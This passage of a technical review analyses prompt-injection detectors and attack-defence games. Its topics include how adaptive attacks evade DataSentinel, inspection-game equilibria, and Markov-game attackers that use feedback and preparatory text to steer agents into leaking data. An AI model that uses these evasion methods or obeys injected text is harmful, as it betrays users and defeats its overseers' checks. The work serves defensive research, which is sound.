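|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 92 | 0 | 7.0 | 46.5 |
| Natural language inference | 97 | 0 | 8.5 | 87.3 |
| Duplicate sentence detection | 100 | 0 | 11.7 | 88.2 |
| Sentiment analysis | 85 | 0 | 10.5 | 93.7 |
| Spam detection | 79 | 1 | 4.8 | 95.0 |
| Grammar correction | 81 | 0 | 4.5 | 97.5 |
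| Hate detection | 82 | 0 | 10.0 | 98.7 |

The fine-tuned detector missed 46.5% to 98.7% of the attacks, depending on the injected task. It did best on summarisation, the only task used in its training, which fits the argument about restricted search. The attacks also worked on the backend models. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the backend and sentiment analysis as the injected task, the attacker's average score was 93.8% without the detector and 88.8% with it.

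The contaminated inputs contained no legitimate text, which favoured the attacker. This fits an attacker who owns the whole page, but the rates could be different for someone who can only add a comment below an article.

### Did fine-tuning make the detector worse?

Choudhary and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning made the detector worse, since the untuned model missed at most 11.7% of the same attacks. But it missed so few because it flagged most inputs, including 79% to 100% of clean ones. On duplicate sentence detection, it flagged clean inputs more often (100%) than contaminated ones (88.3%).

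A fair comparison would hold the false positive rate equal. Averaged over the seven tasks, the untuned model flagged 88% of clean inputs and about 92% of attacks, while the fine-tuned one flagged 0.14% of clean inputs and about 13% of attacks. If a developer matched the fine-tuned model's false positive rate by acting on only one in 600 of the untuned model's alarms, chosen at random, the untuned model would stop about 0.15% of attacks, roughly a ninetieth of what the fine-tuned one stops. Setting a threshold on the probability of the key might work better than ignoring alarms at random, but the paper does not report such a test.

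The same problem affects the paper's claim that fine-tuning helps only marginally against the older Combined Attack. The untuned model missed between 0.8% and 8.5% of those attacks and the fine-tuned model missed none, but the gain is larger when false alarms are also counted.

The two groups also report different false positive rates for the untuned model. Liu and colleagues measured only 1% to 10% for known-answer detection with an untuned Mistral-7B on the same seven tasks. One possible cause is the version of the model. Choudhary and colleagues link to the basic pretrained version, which was not trained to follow instructions and may often fail to repeat a key even when the input contains no injection. If the lower rates are typical, an untuned detector could still be better than the fine-tuned one against this attack, but neither paper tests that combination. Either way, the fine-tuned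 detector's miss rates are high enough to refute the claim that it withstands adaptive attacks.

### Why the original adaptive tests looked better

Liu and colleagues tested their own detector against two handwritten attacks and one optimised attack, always with sentiment analysis as the injected task. The detector caught every instance of both handwritten attacks, the first of which relied on much the same idea as the 2025 re-test. When the target task was something other than sentiment analysis, the optimised attack evaded the detector in at most 6% of cases.

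These tests show that training against a simulated attacker helped. The variant that Liu and colleagues trained without one missed 16% to 43% of the optimised attacks on the six other target tasks, and up to 98% of the instances of the second handwritten attack. But the full method's results are hard to reconcile with the re-test. With sentiment analysis as the injected task, a handwritten attack got through 0% of the time in one paper and 93.7% in the other.

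The attack's wording is the most likely explanation. A handwritten attack is only one of the many texts an attacker could use, and a detector that stops one wording can fail on another with the same meaning. The position of the injected text may also matter, since Liu and colleagues placed clean data before the injection and Choudhary and colleagues left it out. The released model may also differ from the one in the original tests. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, its file name contains "checkpoint-5000", but the default settings in *DataSentinel* give only 1,500 updates.

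In theory, the optimised attack was stronger than any handwritten text, because it could change every token and had access to the weights of both models. It had no access to the key, so each iteration used a new random one. But it ran for only 50 iterations, and it was optimised for an output that matched the key exactly, while the detection rule only requires the key to appear somewhere in the output. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work with whole texts.

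Nasr and colleagues attacked *DataSentinel* with a language model that proposed injections, received a score for each and updated its weights by reinforcement learning. They tested the attack on sentiment analysis and spam detection, with one as the target task and the other as the injected task. The attack evaded the detector in every case and reached over 80% accuracy on the injected task, about the same as without a defence.

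The injections it found changed the meaning of the task's terms and left the form of the output alone. They did not rely on an injected instruction to make the model return the key. The detection model probably repeated the key because nothing in the injection competed with the detection instruction, which would make this an $\varepsilon_1$ failure. If so, fixing only $\varepsilon_2$ would not stop these attacks.

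*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) also reports a 100% failure rate for *DataSentinel* under an adaptive attack. This result is consistent with the two larger tests, but it is weaker evidence because the paper proposes a rival defence and presents the attack as an example in an appendix.

### Proposed remedies

The remedy closest to the minimax approach is to add to the training data injections that make the model output the key. Choudhary and colleagues object that an attacker can reword such an injection in practically unlimited ways, though they admit that any defence faces this difficulty. They object more specifically that the training would have conflicting goals, because the model should follow injected instructions in general but not the ones that make it output the key. They did not retrain a detector to test how serious this conflict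 is.

The defender could also keep the detection instruction secret. According to Choudhary and colleagues, an attacker can still exploit the fact that the detection instruction has an answer fixed in advance, whereas the answer to the target instruction depends on the data. A capable model may be able to tell the two instructions apart without seeing their exact wording beforehand, and better instruction-following would make this easier. Secrecy would probably make an attack harder, but Choudhary and colleagues do not measure by how much.

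The defender could also run the detector on every slice of the data and raise an alarm if any slice fails. This might isolate a plain injected instruction from the text that protects it. But a text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 contiguous slices. At the 1.6 seconds per query that Liu and colleagues measured, checking them one after another would take more than nine days. Checking only whole sentences or paragraphs would be much faster. Either way, the attacker can try to word the injection so that no slice triggers the detector on its own, and each additional slice of a clean page adds another chance of a false alarm.

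Choudhary and colleagues therefore recommend using the detection model as a plain classifier, without requiring it to follow injected instructions. A plain classifier needs no key, but the ones that Liu and colleagues tested performed poorly. Mistral-7B flagged 89% to 100% of clean data when asked whether it contained injected instructions, and a classifier trained against a simulated attacker flagged 30% to 72% of it. A model that gives its verdict in words may also follow an injected instruction that dictates the verdict. Conventional classifiers are not safe from adaptive attacks either, since Nasr and colleagues evaded all four stand-alone detectors they tried.

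The other recommendation is to examine what happens inside the model instead of relying on its output. *AlignSentinel*, the 2026 detector from Jia and colleagues, does this by computing class probabilities from attention weights. It has no key for an injected instruction to reproduce, so it avoids the $\varepsilon_2$ failure. Jia and colleagues also tested it against an adaptive attack, following the framework of Choudhary and colleagues, among others. The attacker optimised the injected instruction to force a chosen answer from the model and to lower the detector's confidence that the instruction was misaligned with the user's task. The false negative rate rose only slightly, which is encouraging. However, the lower-bound argument still applies, and *DataSentinel* also did well in its developers' own adaptive tests.

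*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* instead removes malicious instructions from the data. If that works, the application can still use the rest, and an attacker can no longer shut it down by triggering an alarm.

### What convergence proofs assume

A detector can still be evaded even if the game used to train it, between an attacker and a guard model, provably converges. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that detects harmful content in several languages, not prompt injection. A generator rewrites labelled examples into versions that the classifier is likely to get wrong, and the classifier trains on those versions. The paper proves that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It also proves that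 alternating updates converge to the equilibrium linearly, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round.

Let $p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ for the text $\tilde{x}$, and let $p_\phi$ be the generator's distribution over texts. The game is

$$\min_{p_\theta}\,\max_{p_\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_\phi}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

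The last term penalises the generator for moving away from a fixed reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Deng and colleagues' proof assumes that the set of possible texts is finite, that the classifier gives each label at least some fixed probability, and that every text appears with at least some fixed probability $\alpha$. It also assumes that both players find exact best responses and can choose any suitable probability distribution, whereas real training adjusts a network's weights and may get stuck. There are about $10^{94}$ passages of twenty tokens, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed $10^{-94}$. A convergence rate that depends on such a small constant may be too slow to be useful.

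The penalty also limits the attacker. The generator's best response is

$$p_\phi(\tilde{x}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{x})\; p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one text and 0.01 on another, and the reference model assigns the two texts equal probability. With $\beta = 1$, the generator produces the second text 90 times as often as the first. With $\beta = 10$, the ratio falls to about 1.6. When $\beta$ is large, the generator hardly reacts to the classifier, which makes convergence easier but the simulated attacker weak. The theorem guarantees convergence for an "appropriately chosen" $\beta$, which may be too large to represent a determined attacker, since real attackers face no penalty for writing differently from a reference model.

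The algorithm that Deng and colleagues use in practice also differs from the one in the theorem, so the proof does not cover it. It adds only misclassified examples to a growing dataset and retrains the classifier from scratch in each round. This appears to be a good way to produce training data, since the resulting small classifier beat the previous best by nearly 10% on English benchmarks. Even exact convergence would not imply a low error rate. In the game with detectors A and B, the attacker still succeeds with probability 0.42 at equilibrium.

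*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion for a model that trains against an attacker who writes harmful prompts. If both players converge to a Nash equilibrium, the model's response to every prompt is safe according to the reward function used in the game. The paper concedes that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. *MAGIC* points out that this guarantee applies only to the average reward over the model's possible responses to a prompt, so some responses can still be unsafe if others raise the average enough.

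## Deciding what to inspect when checks and false alarms cost something

*DataSentinel* checks every page. Liu and colleagues measured 1.6 seconds per check, so an agent that reads 50 pages for one task would wait 80 seconds for its detector. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a checkpoint for the results of an agent's tools, and considers a check that adds seconds to every tool call unusable in an interactive agent. False alarms also harm the user, who loses a harmless page.

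The attacker gains nothing from the resources the defender uses on checks, so the two sides' payoffs are no longer exact opposites. Most senders are innocent, and the defender doesn't know in advance which ones are malicious.

### Hidden types and beliefs

In a Bayesian game, each player has a type that the others cannot see, such as benign or malicious. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the players start with the same probabilities for each type, called a common prior, and update their beliefs as they observe each other's actions. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payoff, given its type and beliefs, by changing only its own strategy.

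Suppose that 5% of websites are malicious and plant an injection on every page, and that a detector flags 90% of contaminated pages and 2% of clean ones. After one flagged page, the probability that the site is malicious is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.70$$

After one page passes, the estimated probability that the site is malicious is about 0.005. The defender could then save money by checking the site less often. But a malicious site that publishes clean pages for a while will look safer than it is, because the calculation assumes that malicious sites always attack.

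### A Bayesian game on edge servers

*Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (Huang, Meng and Jia, 2025) models a service in which small servers near the users, called edge servers, pass prompts to a language model in the cloud. Each edge server has a detector and a database of known benign and malicious prompts. The paper models the service as a game with several stages and three types of player. Benign users choose the server that should answer fastest, malicious users choose the one where they can waste the most computation, and the defenders, who own the servers, choose which waiting prompts to check.

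Let $f$ be the computation that the cloud model needs for a prompt and $h$ the computation that a check needs. Set $z$ to 1 if the defender checks the prompt, and $\eta$ to 1 if the check flags it. The total computation is then

$$C = f + z\,(h - \eta f)$$

Every check adds $h$ to the defender's total cost and saves $f$ if it stops the prompt. The defender must choose $z$ before it knows $\eta$, so it relies on a belief about each prompt, which it updates from recent detection results and the prompt's similarity to those in the database. It adds checks to its plan one at a time and stops when the next would raise its total cost, which also includes delays to users, by more than a preset threshold. Huang and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium.

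They tested the method with three edge servers, a 7-billion-parameter model in the cloud and 20 players, four of them malicious. Compared with no detection, the method reduced benign users' latency per token by about 16% and GPU memory and utilisation by about 18% each. But without the database, selective checking saved less GPU capacity than checking every prompt, so the game alone does not explain the gains. The comparison also leaves out how many malicious prompts each strategy let through.

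The model fits prompt injection poorly. In the model, a missed attack only wastes the defender's computation and time, so a short injection that makes an agent send out a private file would do almost no harm. Malicious users send harmful prompts at random and choose only the server, so no defence can deter them. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent, so the defender's belief should be about whoever wrote the page.

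### Stackelberg models of jailbreaks and phishing

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat jailbreaking as a dialogue in which the defender leads. In each round, the defender commits to accepting, rejecting or redirecting a prompt, and the attacker sees the response and writes the next prompt. In principle, backward induction solves the game by finding the best moves in the last round and working back to the first. The defender needs to look ahead because a polite redirection that is harmless in itself may give the attacker an opening for a follow-up.

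The attacker gets 1 and the defender loses 1 if a jailbreak occurs, and otherwise both get 0. Because the defender loses nothing by rejecting a harmless question, it can get the best possible payoff by rejecting everything, which no real service could accept.

The full game tree is too large to search, so Han and Zhu's defence simulates likely attacks from the current point in the dialogue. It stores prompts that led to jailbreaks and blocks new ones with similar meanings. On DeepSeek-V3, with 200 attempts, an attacker that concentrated on promising lines found 79.0 jailbreaks on average without the defence and 39.4 with it. On Llama-3.1-70B, with 100 attempts, the number fell only from 33.8 to 27.2. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence would hardly disturb ordinary use. But the prompts in these runs came from a simulated attacker, so the runs can't measure the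 false positive rate.

Looking ahead also helps against injections when the attacker controls several texts that an agent reads in turn. *CoER* models injection itself and lets later injections depend on the consequences of earlier ones. Han and Zhu's assumption of perfect information does not hold here, because the author of a web page normally cannot read the agent's conversation. Blocking an injection also interrupts an innocent user's task instead of the attacker's dialogue.

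In Zhu's *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), the attacker and the receiver both use language models. The attacker moves first by sending a message, and the receiver responds. This order fits an injection written before the agent reads it. The attacker does not know how the receiver reasons, so it considers a family of simplified models of the receiver and chooses the one that best matches the receiver's observed responses. It then writes the message that does best against that model. At equilibrium, the attacker does not need to change its message or its choice of model.

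Zhu illustrates this with a phishing email, using assumed probabilities. The attacker's model produces the intended email with probability 0.94 and the receiver clicks its link with probability 0.27, so the attack succeeds about 25% of the time. The attacker loses nothing by sending the email, so the example cannot show when an attacker would give up.

### An inspection game

Inspection games include the costs that these models leave out. An inspector decides whether to run a check, and another player decides whether to break a rule when a check might catch the violation. Suppose a check costs the defender 1 and catches 90% of attacks, and a missed attack costs the defender 50. An attempt costs the attacker 1, and a success is worth 5. The table gives the expected payoffs for one input.

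| | Attacker attacks | Attacker does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects | Defender −6, attacker −0.5 | Defender −1, attacker 0 |
| Defender does not inspect | Defender −50, attacker 4 | Both 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the defender always inspects, the attacker doesn't attack, so the defender can save money by not inspecting. Once the defender stops inspecting, the attacker attacks, and inspecting is worthwhile again.

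Let $q$ be the share of inputs that the defender inspects and $a$ the share that are attacks. At equilibrium, each side must be indifferent between its two options. For the attacker, this means that attacking pays nothing on average:

$$5\,(1 - 0.9q) - 1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{8}{9} \approx 89\%$$

For the defender, inspecting must cost as much as not inspecting:

$$1 + 5a = 50a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \tfrac{1}{45} \approx 2.2\%$$

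Each attack then succeeds with probability 0.2, so about 0.44% of all inputs are successful attacks. The defender's average cost per input is $50/45 \approx 1.11$. If the defender can publicly commit to inspecting slightly more than 89% of inputs, the attacker does not attack and the average cost falls to about 0.89.

Now suppose that the detector also flags 2% of clean inputs, at a cost of 5 per false alarm. Inspecting a clean input then costs 0.1 more on average, and the defender's condition becomes

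$$1 + 0.1\,(1-a) + 5a = 50a \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \tfrac{1.1}{45.1} \approx 2.4\%$$

The inspection rate stays at 89% because it depends only on the attacker's payoffs, while the attack share depends only on the defender's. If a successful attack is worth 8 to the attacker instead of 5, the defender inspects 97% of inputs, but the attack share does not change. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses the same effect as the "paradox of penalties", in which harsher punishment leads to fewer inspections but does not reduce violations.

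Cheaper checks reduce attacks. Without false alarms, halving the price of a check also halves the attack share, to 1.1%. One way to save money is to run the expensive detector only on suspicious inputs. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) does this for adversarial prompts, using a score to decide when to call a guard model that takes about half a second per prompt. This approach misses any attack that gets a low score.

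### When no inspection rate deters the attacker

Write $g$ for the attacker's gain from a success, $k$ for the cost of an attempt and $c$ for the catch rate. Attacking pays on average $g(1-cq) - k$. Even if the defender inspects everything, so that $q = 1$, attacking is still profitable when

$$\frac{g}{k} > \frac{1}{1-c}$$

With a catch rate of 90%, the right-hand side is 10, so no inspection rate can deter an attacker whose gain exceeds ten times the cost of an attempt. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives an equivalent threshold for attacks on defended systems in general.

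A planted web page can easily exceed this ratio. If it costs 1 to write and 1,000 agents read it, each attempt costs 0.001. With a gain of 5 per success, the defender would need to catch 99.98% of attacks to make the page unprofitable.

Checks can be worth running even when they do not deter attackers, because each check on an attack prevents an expected loss of 45. If we ignore false alarms, inspecting every input is worthwhile when more than 1 in 45 is an attack. If only 1% of senders are malicious and they always attack, the defender loses an average of 1.05 per input by inspecting everything and 0.50 by inspecting nothing. With these numbers it should inspect nothing, but if a missed attack causes a loss of 500 instead of 50, it should inspect everything.

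The defender could also make attempts more expensive for the attacker. *Security Without Detection* (2025) calculates that a defence for small networked devices could cost an attacker between $1.10 and $312, depending on the price of computation, while the defender pays about half a cent. But the paper excludes attacks that need only one attempt and attackers with almost no marginal costs. It is also hard to impose a cost on an attacker who injects a prompt through a web page, because the agent fetches the page and the attacker never sends the defender a request.

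Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use indirect injection as a motivating example and let the defender pay for better protection. Before the attacker moves, the defender chooses a rate $m$ at which it finds and closes weaknesses and a rate $\mu$ at which it repairs a compromised system. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend on finding a weakness first. A successful attacker gains $v$ per unit of time until the repair. If $r$ is the attacker's discovery rate per unit of effort and $c_A$ the cost of that unit, the attacker gives up exactly when

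$$m\mu \;\ge\; \frac{vr}{c_A}$$

In this model, the defender can always deter the attacker by spending enough, but the spending required grows without limit as the attacker's search cost, $c_A$, approaches zero. When the least expensive way to deter the attacker combines extra discovery and extra repair, cutting $c_A$ to a quarter of its value more than doubles the spending required.

Deterrence may also cost more than the losses it prevents. In one numerical example, the defender does best to deter the attacker when the search cost is 0.6, but to spend only on faster repair when it is 0.125. In the second case, the attacker still succeeds about 73% of the time, but the expected time under compromise is 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who can improve only discovery. Majumdar and Chavan chose these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks.

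### Testing the assumptions

Defenders can estimate the cost of their checks, but they rarely know what an attack is worth to the attacker. In the inspection game, if a successful attack is worth 20 instead of 5, attacking is profitable even under full inspection. Real attackers have no fixed rewards, but the payoffs are known in Tensor Trust, an online game studied in *What Victims Take Away* (2026). There, a successful injection takes 5% or 10% of the defender's balance, and a failed one gives the defender a small amount.

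A missed injection also does no harm if the backend model ignores it. *BASIS* (2026) therefore separates injections that take control of the model from those it would resist, and counts blocking the second kind as an unnecessary burden on the user. If the backend model in the inspection game follows only 30% of the injections that reach it, and there are no false alarms, the equilibrium inspection rate falls from 89% to 37% and the attack share rises from 2.2% to 7.4%, but the defender's average cost stays at 1.11. The more resistant model lowers the defender's cost only if the defender can commit to an inspection rate, in which case the cost falls from 0.89 to 0.37.

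Attackers may also fail to choose the most profitable option. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies a model in which a follower chooses better options more often but not always. The follower chooses at random when the parameter $\lambda$ is zero and approaches an exact best response as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. In the usual logistic version, an attacker with expected payoff $U$ attacks with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda U})$. The 89% inspection rate is just enough to deter a perfectly rational attacker, but $U$ is zero there, so this attacker still attacks half the time. Even under full inspection, an attacker with $\lambda = 5$ attacks 7.6% of the time.

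The assumed error rates are optimistic too. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested language models as guards against two kinds of attack through the skill files that agents load. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% and 12% of successful attacks, respectively, but blocked 42% and 40% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded. With the error rates for the first kind and a cost of 5 per false alarm, the equilibrium attack share in the inspection game is 6.2%. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of the runs without a successful attack but missed 36% and 44% of successful attacks. At those miss rates, inspection deters only attackers whose gain is less than about 2.8 or 2.3 times the cost of an attempt, so the attacker in the example would always attack.

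The catch rate may not stay fixed either. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries but only 66% at the full budget. In a simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), at least one of ten attempts succeeded 86.5% of the time when the detector caught a fixed 60% of attacks, compared with 99.8% under an earlier assumption that protection erodes. The paper had not measured the detector's catch rate.

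## The attacker as a policy in a Markov game

The inspection game treats every input as a separate contest, but an agent reads many tool results during a single task, and an attacker may control text in several of them. *CoER* gives the example of an agent buying something for a user. The agent ignores a first injection, and the attacker then writes a second one based on how the agent reacted. The agent may complete the purchase and still leak a one-time password. *PIPETTE* (2026) adds that an injection contaminates the agent's context at every step after the agent reads it, so its effect may appear much later in the task.

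This attacker chooses an adversarial policy rather than a single text. The policy is a rule that maps what the attacker has observed so far to the next injected text.

### States, actions and observations

In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the current state and on what the players do in it. *CoER* uses a version with a limited number of steps, in which the two sides take turns and neither sees the whole state:

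$$\mathcal{G}_c = \big(\mathcal{S},\, P_c,\, H_c;\;\; \mathcal{A}_D,\, \Omega_D,\, R_D;\;\; \mathcal{A}_A,\, \Omega_A,\, R_A\big)$$

The subscript $D$ stands for the defender, here the agent itself, and $A$ for the attacker. The configuration $c$ fixes the user's task, the attacker's goal, the initial contents of the tools and the sites where the attacker may write. The other parts are:

- $\mathcal{S}$, the set of states. A state records the contents of the tools, the history of each side, the sites already used, whose turn it is and how much of the budget is left.
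- $\mathcal{A}_D$, the agent's possible messages and tool calls, and $\mathcal{A}_A$, the texts the attacker can write.
- $P_c$, the rule that produces the next state by running a tool or inserting the attacker's text.
- $\Omega_D$ and $\Omega_A$, which determine what each side observes.
- $R_D$ and $R_A$, the rewards at the end of the run.
- $H_c$, the horizon, which limits the length of the run.

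The state has to include the histories because a language model's next action depends on everything in its context. The contents of the inbox and the bank account alone would not be enough to predict that action.

The attacker can write at a site only when the agent retrieves the text there, and only once per site. The legitimate text around the site stays unchanged. The attacker's opportunities therefore depend on the agent's choices. For example, if the agent never opens the inbox, the attacker cannot write there.

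At each site, the attacker sees its goal, the surrounding text, its own earlier attempts and whether the goal is still unmet. It also sees up to 6,000 characters of the agent's public trace, which consists of the user's task, the agent's messages and tool calls, and excerpts from the results. It does not see the agent's private reasoning, system prompt or weights, or sites the agent has not reached. The record of earlier attempts and the trace both reset with each run.

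Few real attackers would see this much. The operator of a malicious tool sees the requests the agent sends to that tool, but not the agent's calls to other tools, and a web page's author usually sees even less. But *CoER*'s attacker cannot add sites or rewrite the text around them, so its success rate is not an upper limit for every attacker.

### Rewards when both tasks succeed

At the end of a run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it carried out the injected task. *PIPETTE* also keeps the two checks separate. *CoER* turns the results into the following rewards, assuming that all of the attacker's texts were in a valid format:

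| | Injected task not done | Injected task done |
|---|---|---|
| User's task done | Agent 1, attacker 0.05 | Agent −1, attacker 1 |
| User's task not done | Agent −0.2, attacker 0.05 | Agent −1, attacker 1 |

The game is not zero-sum, and adding a constant would not make it so, because the sum of the two rewards varies between cells. The sum is 1.05 in one cell, −0.15 in another and 0 in the other two. When the attack fails, the agent's reward depends on whether the user's task gets done, but the attacker's does not.

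A zero-sum model, which gives the attacker the exact opposite of the agent's reward, could predict the wrong attack. Suppose one injection always makes the agent give up without leaking anything, and another leaks a password 30% of the time and otherwise lets the user's task finish normally. A zero-sum attacker would get 0.2 from the first and $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$ from the second, so it would choose the first. An attacker with the rewards in the table would get 0.05 from the first and about 0.34 from the second, so it would choose the second. A developer who trained an agent only against the zero-sum attacker might prepare it for sabotage rather than password theft.

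The zero-sum model still gives a lower bound on the agent's reward, because no attacker with the same powers can reduce that reward further than one who minimises it. In the example, the agent's reward is −0.2 under sabotage and 0.4 under the password attack. But the bound does not apply to the attack success rate, which is zero under sabotage and 30% under the password attack.

Agents often complete both the user's task and the injected one. Against *CoER*'s attacker, an agent without special training completed the user's task in 61.1% of runs, but it completed only the user's task in just 39.6%. It therefore completed both in about 21.5% of runs, or roughly half of all successful attacks. A user who judges the agent by whether the purchase went through would miss those attacks.

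Some attackers may want the user's task to succeed, because a satisfied user is less likely to investigate. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) allows for such motives by letting the adversary have any objective. That objective can oppose the victim's, coincide with it, or concern something else, such as steering a robot arm to a different target.

The size of the rewards also involves a judgement about harm. If $u$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task safely and $a$ is the attack success rate, *CoER* shows that the agent's average reward is

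$$\mathbb{E}[R_D] = 1.2\,u - 0.8\,a - 0.2$$

An agent that refuses to do anything scores −0.2. The untrained agent, with $u = 0.396$ and an attack success rate of 41.3%, scores about −0.06, so it ranks higher. That ranking may be reasonable for an assistant that writes summaries, but a bank would probably want a larger penalty for successful attacks.

### A fixed agent leaves a decision problem

Solving a game with two learning players is difficult. The attacker's side becomes much simpler once the agent stops changing. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that if the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, y)$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the attacker does $a$ and the agent does $y$, and let $\pi_D(y \mid s)$ be the probability that the fixed agent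 does $y$. The attacker then faces the transition probabilities

$$T_{\pi_D}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{y} \pi_D(y \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, y)$$

The rewards change in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, a decision problem with one player, which ordinary reinforcement learning can address. The attacker does not need the agent's weights, because it can learn by trying actions and observing the results. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed victim by noting that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) prove a similar reduction for games in which the attacker sees only part of the state. The problem is then partially observable, as in *CoER*, and the attacker's best action can depend on everything it has seen.

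The worst-case attack success rate of a fixed agent is therefore the optimal value of the attacker's decision problem:

$$V^*(\pi_D) = \max_{\pi_A}\; \Pr\big(\text{injected task done} \mid \pi_A, \pi_D\big)$$

The agent's worst-case robustness is $1 - V^*(\pi_D)$. Suppose the attacker can write at two sites, and a direct injection works 30% of the time at either one. The attacker can instead use the first site for harmless-looking text that achieves nothing by itself but raises the success rate at the second site to 80%. Injecting directly at both sites succeeds with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$, while preparing at the first site and injecting at the second succeeds with probability 0.8. The worst-case attack success rate is therefore 80%, although no single injection succeeds more than 30% of the time without the preparatory text.

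The attacker doesn't have to randomise either. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) proves that, for attacks that alter what an agent observes, at least one optimal attacker against a fixed policy is deterministic. In the game with two detectors, the attacker mixed its injection styles because the defender could have exploited a predictable choice, which a fixed agent can't do.

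### Adversarial policies in simulated games

Gleave and colleagues tested the reduction on simulated robots that others had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The researchers trained a new blocker for less than 3% of the runner's training time, and it won 86% of episodes against the runner, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It lay on the ground in positions that made the runner act badly, and never stood up. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the attack worked through what the runner observed and not through physical obstruction.

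Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time in this game. The runner could therefore cope with unfamiliar behaviour in general, and testing it against odd but unoptimised opponents would have missed the weakness. Further training against the adversarial blocker protected the runner from that blocker, but repeating the attack produced another that beat it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, study an attacker who changes only what the agent observes. This is closer to prompt injection, since a false sentence in an email changes what the agent reads but not the actual account balance. In their simplest example, an agent on a small grid follows an optimal path to a target. An attacker who can shift the agent's perceived position by one cell makes it run into a trap repeatedly.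 The agent's policy was an exact solution, not a neural network's approximation, so learning the same policy more accurately would not have helped. The agent failed because it acted on its observations as if they were true.

The defender has the harder problem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) shows that the worst attacker against a fixed policy is not difficult to find in this setting, at least when the states are few enough to list. But there may be no best policy against such attackers among those that use only the current observation. Zhang and colleagues found that agents with memory could be more robust, since past observations help reveal a false one. A language model agent's context serves as its memory, but it also retains earlier injections.

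The attacker's problem is also hard in text, because no one can list all the states and actions. In game theory, a policy's exploitability is its performance against a worst-case opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, estimate it in large games by training an opponent with search and reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) similarly trains opponents against an AI that plays Liar's Poker, which won about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Like the results of the restricted search in *DataSentinel*, these are only lower bounds on what a perfect opponent could achieve, so a learned attacker's success against an agent may fall short of $V^*(\pi_D)$.

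### What feedback is worth to the attacker

The attacker in *CoER* sees how the agent reacts before it writes again, while an attacker who plants all of its texts in advance sees nothing. Let $\Pi_{\text{full}}$ be the set of attack policies that can use this feedback and $\Pi_{\text{blind}}$ the set of those that can't, with the same agent, the same sites and the same number of attempts. Then

$$\max_{\pi_A \in \Pi_{\text{full}}} \Pr(\text{success}) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi_A \in \Pi_{\text{blind}}} \Pr(\text{success})$$

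An attacker who receives feedback can ignore it, so every policy in $\Pi_{\text{blind}}$ is also in $\Pi_{\text{full}}$. Against the same agent, such a policy produces the same texts with the same probabilities whether or not feedback is available, so it succeeds equally often. The maximum success rate over $\Pi_{\text{full}}$ is therefore at least as high as the maximum over $\Pi_{\text{blind}}$.

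An example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an agent begins each run in one of two equally likely modes, and its trace shows which. One injection works only in the first mode and another only in the second. A blind attacker with a single attempt, who uses the first injection with probability $q$, succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$. An attacker who sees the trace picks the right injection and always succeeds. If the trace indicates the correct mode only 80% of the time, the observing attacker succeeds 80% of the time.

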